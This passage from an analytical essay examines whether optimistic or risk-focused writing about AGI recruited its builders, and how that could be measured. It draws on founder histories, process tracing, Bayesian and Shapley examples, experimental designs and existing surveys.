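One of Liang's recent remarks resembles Good's argument. According to The Low Down's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting*, he told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek's next model should help build the one after it, and that this was the fastest route to AGI. Liang has not confirmed the transcript. Even if it is accurate, he could have had the idea without reading Good, because every leading laboratory was using AI to speed up its own research by then.

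| Person | Earliest influence he names or others report | When | Contact with optimists or risk writers | Still in the group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman | Turing's 1950 paper | Gap year before Harvard | Safety reading group by 2015 | No |
| Sutskever | Programming, and the puzzle of learning | Childhood and teens | Musk and Altman's plan in 2015, a critical essay in 2016 | No, but he chose his field first |
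| Page | Perhaps his father's research | Early in his career or before | Kurzweil's later work at Google | No, but he may have had the ambition first |
| Liang | Studying AI at university | By 2008 | None known | Yes |

### What these histories can miss

Liang's silence about both literatures doesn't show that he read neither. The 2023 interview was his first in public, and Yu asked mostly about chips, hiring and money, so Liang had little occasion to mention a book from his student days. A Chinese engineer of his generation could easily have come across Kurzweil's forecasts without thinking them worth mentioning.

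People also pick up ideas from books they haven't read. Musk heard his first warning from Hassabis over lunch. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so someone who got the idea of a dangerous thinking computer from HAL 9000 may have been influenced by Good without knowing his name. Sutskever could have heard similar ideas from other students in Toronto.

The strict rule for removing people from the group makes it too small, even though missing records make it look too large. The rule excludes Page because of ideas he may have encountered only after making up his mind, and it can exclude someone who read a warning but wasn't influenced by it. Four famous men are also a poor sample of the thousands of engineers who work on AGI, most of whom have never said publicly how they got into it.

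### Recruitment by results and money

After 2012, people could judge AI by what it did. Liang, Brockman and Amodei all mention AlexNet when they explain why they came to think AI would work. Sutskever made it with Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, after realising in about 2010 or 2011 that they could train very large neural networks, as he recalled in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. So one of the strongest influences on AGI's later builders was the work of someone who apparently hadn't been drawn to AI by Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. AlexNet showed only that neural networks could recognise objects, and a programmer impressed by that could just as well have gone to work on image recognition, but Brockman and Amodei already had larger ambitions.

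When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent, according to Hodson. A return that large could attract investors who had no opinion about the singularity. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, so at this stage researchers were drawn by salaries from a rich parent company, not by a share of profits. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google when he joined OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

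Few people would refuse that much, and OpenAI couldn't keep relying on those who did. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that within a couple of years the company's founders concluded they needed a for-profit arm to attract the best researchers and raise large sums. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly acquiring AI expertise is both a technical and emotional journey* described the deal as supporting both OpenAI's AGI mission and joint work on Microsoft's cloud business, so even then a buyer could want the products without caring much about AGI.

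ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made the commercial case obvious. Liang began hiring for what became DeepSeek at the end of that year. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion three months after its founding. Altman recalls that ten years earlier people had been afraid even to talk to him about starting an AGI project. By May 2026 OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth $850 billion, of which Brockman owned about $30 billion and Sutskever about $7 billion. Liang had once said he couldn't justify DeepSeek on commercial grounds, but that month it raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, 40 per cent of it from Liang himself.

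Other builders are drawn by money, and they probably owe little to either literature directly. In the 2026 transcript, Liang complains that China has far too many companies training large models because everyone expects high profits, and predicts that some will stop when the profits disappoint. He had told Yu in 2023 that believers in AI were there before the boom and would be there after it, and that one could recognise them because they bought chips in bulk or signed long contracts instead of renting for a few months.

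Risk writers may still have influenced these builders indirectly. ChatGPT, which drew them in, came from OpenAI, whose largest early donor, Musk, gave money because he was afraid of AGI. Warnings that these builders never read may therefore have helped fund the laboratory whose success they wanted to copy. Even Liang has some connection to this chain of influence. He bought most of his chips before ChatGPT, but OpenAI also made GPT-3, which had convinced him that he would need so many.

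## How the two recruiting effects could be measured apart

Counting founders would be the quickest method, but the result would mean very little because it would leave out everyone who read the same books and never started a laboratory. Legg and perhaps Amodei would count for Kurzweil, Musk for the warnings, and Hassabis and Liang for neither.

Suppose 12 out of 20 founders had read Kurzweil before they took up AI. If 12 out of every 20 of their computer science classmates had read him too, reading him made no visible difference to who became a founder. If only 4 in 20 had, the founders were three times as likely to have read him, and Kurzweil would look more important. But journalists profile founders and seldom ask their old classmates what they read. Information is even scarcer about people whom warnings put off. Even those who left laboratories in 2026 came to public notice only because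 they had joined one first.

The cases also depend on each other. Hassabis alarmed Musk, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A book that helped send Legg back to university may have influenced all three companies, but counting it three times would exaggerate the evidence, which comes from one reader.

Much of the testimony is also late and self-interested. Two people close to Amodei remember different reasons for his turn to AI, and both may be right. He and Legg had come across hopeful and frightening writing by the time they helped found their companies, but a tally would have to count each man under only one kind.

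### Testing one founder's story

Political scientists have the same trouble with revolutions and wars, which are too few and too different for statistics to be much use. One method they use is process tracing, in which a researcher takes a single case, works out what each explanation would have left behind in the record, and looks for it. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), complained that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it or applying it rigorously. He wanted them to pay more attention to describing events carefully and establishing their order.

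The method has four tests. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing proves little because a wrong explanation can pass too. A smoking gun is enough to establish an explanation, but *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* notes that it does not exclude others. Failing to find one weakens the explanation only slightly, because such evidence is often missing even when the explanation is right. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, but BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rare. Any weaker evidence, such as a founder's use of the word "singularity", is a straw in the wind.

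The table applies these tests to some claims about the founders.

| Claim | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings drew Legg into AI | Hoop: he met one before he began his doctorate in 2003 | Probably fails, since his known early influences were enthusiasts |
| The quarrel with Page gave Musk the idea for OpenAI | Hoop: they quarrelled before May 2015 | Fails if the party was in July 2015 |
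| Bostrom's book made Altman afraid of AGI | Hoop: he showed no such fear before July 2014 | Passes on his February 2014 post |
| Fear of AGI led Altman to propose OpenAI | Smoking gun: he gave that reason at the time | Partly passes, because his email also gives Google as a reason |
| Legg's warning hurried Hassabis into founding DeepMind | Smoking gun: a diary or email from 2009 or 2010 | Nothing public, which weakens the claim a little |

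Accounts of the quarrel with Page disagree about the year, so its timing can't serve as a hoop test, which would rule out an explanation that failed it. It is only a straw-in-the-wind test, which can make an explanation somewhat more or less likely.

The tests also work best when only one explanation can be true, but hopeful and frightening books can both have influenced the same founder. Proof that Kurzweil got someone into AI would not rule out that Yudkowsky persuaded the same person to start a company ten years later. A researcher therefore has to test the choice of field, the founding and the funding separately.

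### What a dated notebook would be worth

A researcher can use Bayes' theorem to quantify the strength of such evidence. The researcher multiplies the probability of each explanation before seeing the evidence by the chance of finding that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know why a founder chose her field. Before looking at any records, the researcher gives a probability of 0.4 that optimist writing decided her choice, 0.3 that risk writing did and 0.3 that neither did. The researcher then finds her old notebook. According to its dated entries, she finished an optimist book in March 2005 and applied for a doctorate in AI that May. The first warning she mentions is from 2009.

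| What decided her choice | Before | Chance of such a notebook | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist writing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Risk writing | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.159, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The notebook nearly rules out risk writing as the explanation, because risk writing could have decided her choice only if she read a warning before May 2005 and never wrote it down. The notebook is weaker evidence against the possibility that neither literature mattered, because someone already heading for a career in AI is the sort of person who would read an optimist book that spring.

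Suppose the notebook doesn't exist and she tells the same story to a reporter in 2025. People tell tidy stories about themselves whatever happened, so the chances in the middle column might be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The probability for optimist writing then rises only from 0.40 to 0.50. Most of the evidence about what founders read comes from stories like this, told years later.

Researchers have to guess the chances in the middle column, and their honest guesses could differ. Writing the guesses down at least shows where researchers disagree. Records of what someone read sometimes survive. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive from Herbert Simon's papers at Carnegie Mellon University to study how literature influenced his life and work. For a founder who started after 2000, the equivalent would be old emails, library loans and online book orders,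 most of which are private.

### When a laboratory needs both literatures

Even perfect records would not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose the chance that someone founds a particular laboratory depends on which literatures exist, as in this table of invented numbers.

| | No risk writing | Risk writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No optimist writing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Optimist writing | 0.4 | 0.7 |

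Together the two literatures raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.7, a total effect of 0.6. Without the optimists it would fall to 0.2, a loss of 0.5, and without the risk writers it would fall to 0.4, a loss of 0.3. These losses add up to 0.8, which is more than the total effect.

On their own, optimists add 0.3 and risk writers add 0.1, but together they add 0.6. The extra 0.2 appears only when both are present, perhaps because a founder inspired by one literature raises money from an investor frightened by the other. Removing either literature eliminates that 0.2, so adding the two losses counts it twice.

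A Shapley split avoids this problem by averaging each literature's effect over both orders of arrival. Optimists add 0.3 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, an average of 0.4. Risk writers add 0.1 or 0.3, an average of 0.2. These shares add up to 0.6 and may be a fair way to divide the blame, but they don't measure what would have happened if one literature had been missing. Without risk writers, the chance of the laboratory would still be 0.4, which is 0.3 lower than with both, although their share is only 0.2.

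The averaging also assumes that either literature could have come first, but Joy wrote his warning because of Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky started from Vinge. If risk writing would not have existed without optimist writing, removing the optimists removes both and lowers the chance of the laboratory by the full 0.6, while removing the risk writers lowers it by 0.3. A defender of the risk writers could then truthfully argue that the whole increase depended on the optimists, and Torres could truthfully answer that the risk writers raised the chance by three-quarters, from 0.4 to 0.7.

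The trystimuli blogger expects that optimists would have filled much of the gap left by the risk writers, which implies a different table. Suppose the chance with both literatures is 0.45 instead of 0.7, because most people whom a warning might have recruited had already joined through the optimists. Removing the risk writers then lowers the chance by only 0.05, and removing the optimists lowers it by 0.25. These losses add up to less than the total effect of 0.35 because each literature can partly replace the other.

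The dispute therefore depends on how strongly each literature recruits people and on whether the two reinforce or replace each other. It is hard to learn this from case histories, because Musk and Altman lived in only one of the table's four worlds.

### An experiment with four texts

An experiment could briefly simulate all four worlds by randomly giving each participant an optimist text, a warning, a text that combines the two, or a neutral text about something like weather forecasting. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the texts. Comparing the combined text with the optimist text bears most directly on Torres's charge, because the world without doomers that trystimuli imagines still has optimists in it.

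The texts would be hard to write because real optimist and risk writing make the five claims in the prize message to different degrees, as the scores for Good, Vinge and Kurzweil showed. If the warning put AGI five years away and the optimist text put it fifty years away, the experiment would mostly compare the effects of the dates. The texts should have the same length, the same named author and the same five claims, and should differ only in whether they go on to express hope, alarm or both.

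A fifth group could read the five claims alone, with neither hope nor alarm. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm, and that people who believe in the transformation feel pressure to get there first. If that is right, the bare claims should recruit about as well as the optimist text or the warning. If alarm itself also draws people in, the warning should recruit better than the bare claims.

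Afterwards, participants would rate how far they believe each of the five claims. They would also say, in separate answers, whether they would work on AGI, put money into it, or support restrictions on it. A single scale from "build" to "restrict" would miss people who want both, as Altman did in early 2015. Choices that involve giving something up are better evidence than opinions, so researchers could offer a place on a machine learning course, or £20 to divide between an AI investment fund and a campaign for regulation. They should also contact participants again after a year or two, because career changes take time.

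#### How many people it would take

Suppose that 10 per cent of those who read the neutral text would be willing to work on AGI, and that the warning raises this to 15 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two proportions, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

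*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With proportions of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per group and 2,700 for four groups. Testing whether the two literatures reinforce each other would require about twice as many people per group to detect a five-point interaction, because that estimate combines the random variation of all four groups.

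Groups of this size are practical to recruit, but they are large enough only if the response is fairly common. If the warning raised willingness from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, researchers would need about 7,700 people per group. Founders are much rarer. If one engineer in 10,000 would start an AGI laboratory and a warning doubled that rate, two groups of 680 would contain, on average, 0.07 and 0.14 future founders, so the experiment would probably find none.

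The average could even be misleading about the direction of the effect. Out of 10,000 engineers, a warning might discourage 300 from working on AGI and persuade one to found a company that later hires a thousand. The results would correctly show that the warning discouraged people on average, even though it sped up AGI overall. Recruiting participants who have already founded companies or trained large neural networks would help, but there are few of them and they are busy.

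No experiment can now recreate an engineer's first exposure to the idea of building AGI in 2005. Almost any engineer who took part would already have used ChatGPT and would know, without reading an essay, that people are trying to build AGI.

### What existing experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closest to this design in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does.

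The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. A few headlines can therefore make AI seem slightly more powerful, at least in its power to do harm. In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi also measured how powerful people thought AI was in general, which is closer to the prize message, but their short article concentrates on other outcomes. Their data is online, so someone could use that question to compare the frightening headlines with the hopeful ones without running a new experiment. However, their 19 outcomes did not include willingness to build or fund AGI, and no group read both hopeful and frightening headlines.

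The participants in that research were ordinary members of the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people with the skills to work on AGI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a randomly chosen passage: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, part of Bill Joy's essay, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid near-future scenario, or a neutral WIRED article. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects.

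Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. By the formula above, an experiment with groups of that size could reliably detect only a rise from 10 per cent to about 45 per cent or more. Before-and-after ratings are more sensitive, but Field's result still doesn't rule out a recruiting effect large enough to matter. The experiment also could not have compared the two literatures, because none of the passages was optimist writing.

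Field's survey also included a question on when people should build AGI, which other researchers could reuse. The answers ranged from never to as fast as possible. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated tended to want AGI sooner, and they knew fewer terms from the safety literature. Safety researchers mostly wanted it eventually, but not soon. Yet they agreed more than the academics did that existing methods could produce AGI, rating that statement 3.57 out of 5 against the academics' 2.40. So the people who knew the warnings best accepted more of the prize message but were less eager to build AGI. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, and anyone who had read the warnings and gone to build AGI would have counted as industry staff.

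One of Field's respondents objected to a passage that extrapolated from past trends, because Kurzweil had reasoned the same way in his books. That reader, at least, had trouble telling the optimist's argument from the warning.

Warnings may have more effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk Soares gave about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

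There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just listened to an author may be reluctant to disagree with him. But the pattern fits the idea that a first exposure has more effect than a fifth exposure. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone wanted to build AGI afterward.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 members of the public and found that existential risk had the least power to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The messages called for regulation, so the result is weak evidence about who might want to build AGI. But they remark in a footnote that people in the AI safety community were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, and must be unusual in that respect. If so, a survey of the public could show almost no effect from warnings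 that changed the lives of a few hundred people, some of whom went on to build AI.

#### Danger against rivalry

These experiments all varied what people read about AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead varied the danger in a game. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending each round after that.

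The main analysis covered 338 players. They were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these later comparisons, and the one about being ahead or behind was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

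The players in the game didn't face anything like extinction or read Bostrom. But if people respond more to rivals than to the size of the danger, an experiment on texts should vary the claim that someone else will build AGI separately from the claim that AGI is dangerous. Altman's email of May 2015 contained both claims, and the game suggests that the prospect of Google building AGI may have motivated people more than the danger did.

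*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey covering nine countries, found a similar pattern for weapons. People who saw AI as risky were more willing to support its military use, contrary to the survey's hypothesis. The paper connects this with earlier research in which people who saw foreign competition as a threat gave more support to military AI. The survey shows only that the two views are correlated. People who think AI is powerful may find it both frightening and useful to an army, without either belief causing the other.

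### Asking researchers why they came

Surveys of motives are less artificial than experiments, but they depend on memory. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read and watch. Literature had influenced some of their careers. One named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Others had used fiction to think about ethics or to explain their work to the public.

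Dillon warns that direct influence is very rare and that the famous examples often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, though people like to credit his fiction. The interviews covered twenty people, too few to estimate how many AI researchers either literature recruited, and were mostly about novels and films. Putting the same questions to several hundred engineers at AGI laboratories and to similar engineers elsewhere would provide the comparison that founders' profiles lack.

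Researchers could start from existing surveys of AGI projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched for every active project trying to build AGI and found 45, most of them academic or corporate. The academic projects tended to give the advancement of knowledge as their goal. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, used an improved method and found more. A project's published goal may differ from what first attracted its founder, since curiosity is a more flattering motive to state than ambition. But interviewing the leaders of all these projects, including the ones that failed, would give a much less selected sample than interviewing the founders of three famous companies.

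Training programmes also have useful records of who entered. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* follows people who went through MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety. Three former participants said they were working on AI capabilities, and two of those were helping to train new models at Anthropic. They had prepared for safety work and then helped to build more powerful AI, which is the path Torres describes. One of the two also mentioned alignment work, though, and both might have ended up at Anthropic without MATS. Applicants whom the programme narrowly turned down would be a good comparison. If fewer of them went on to build models, MATS probably had a recruiting effect, at least on people near the borderline.

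### Citations, release dates and rockets

Citation counts mostly measure something other than recruitment. Engineers rarely cite the book that made them want to be engineers, and a citation of Good by a sceptic such as Walsh counts as much as one by a follower. Bibliographies compiled by AGI's builders themselves are more useful. Legg's doctoral thesis, for example, gives a dated list of works he thought worth citing, although he had been committed to AI for years by the time he finished it.

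Release dates offer a more promising test, because readers don't choose when a book comes out. If warnings recruit builders, more people should have started AGI projects after *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014 than earlier trends would predict. OpenAI was founded the following year. But Google had already bought DeepMind and neural networks were improving quickly, so the same rise could have happened without the book. With so few laboratories, no statistical method can separate these causes.

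Applications for doctorates or start-up funding would give larger numbers. Y Combinator receives thousands of applications, and a researcher with access to them could count how many mentioned AGI each month and check whether any named a book. Translation dates would also help, because the same book reaches different countries in different years, while news about AI reaches them all at once. But publishers may translate a book because interest is already rising, so a jump in interest after the translation might not be due to the book.

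Early rocketry is the closest thing to a finished case. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth, from Transylvania, all worked out how rockets could reach space. Tsiolkovsky and Oberth both credited Jules Verne's cheerful stories about a voyage to the Moon with inspiring them. As a boy, Oberth calculated that Verne's giant cannon would have crushed its passengers, and he looked for a better way to launch them. His 1923 book then inspired the young Wernher von Braun, who struggled with its equations and set about learning the mathematics. Hopeful writing can evidently recruit builders decades before anyone can build the thing. The three men reached similar ideas in different countries, which also suggests that spaceflight did not depend on any one of them.

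At sixteen, Goddard read H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians cross space to exterminate humanity, and in 1932 he wrote to Wells about the deep impression it had made. A frightening book can therefore give a reader the ambition to build. But Wells was not warning against rockets, and hardly anyone else was, so the history of rocketry cannot show how written warnings would have affected the field.

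Von Braun's case shows that the people who build a technology may have very different reasons from the people who fund it. He wanted to travel in space. The German army paid for his work from 1932 because it wanted long-range weapons, and in September 1944 it began firing his rockets at London.
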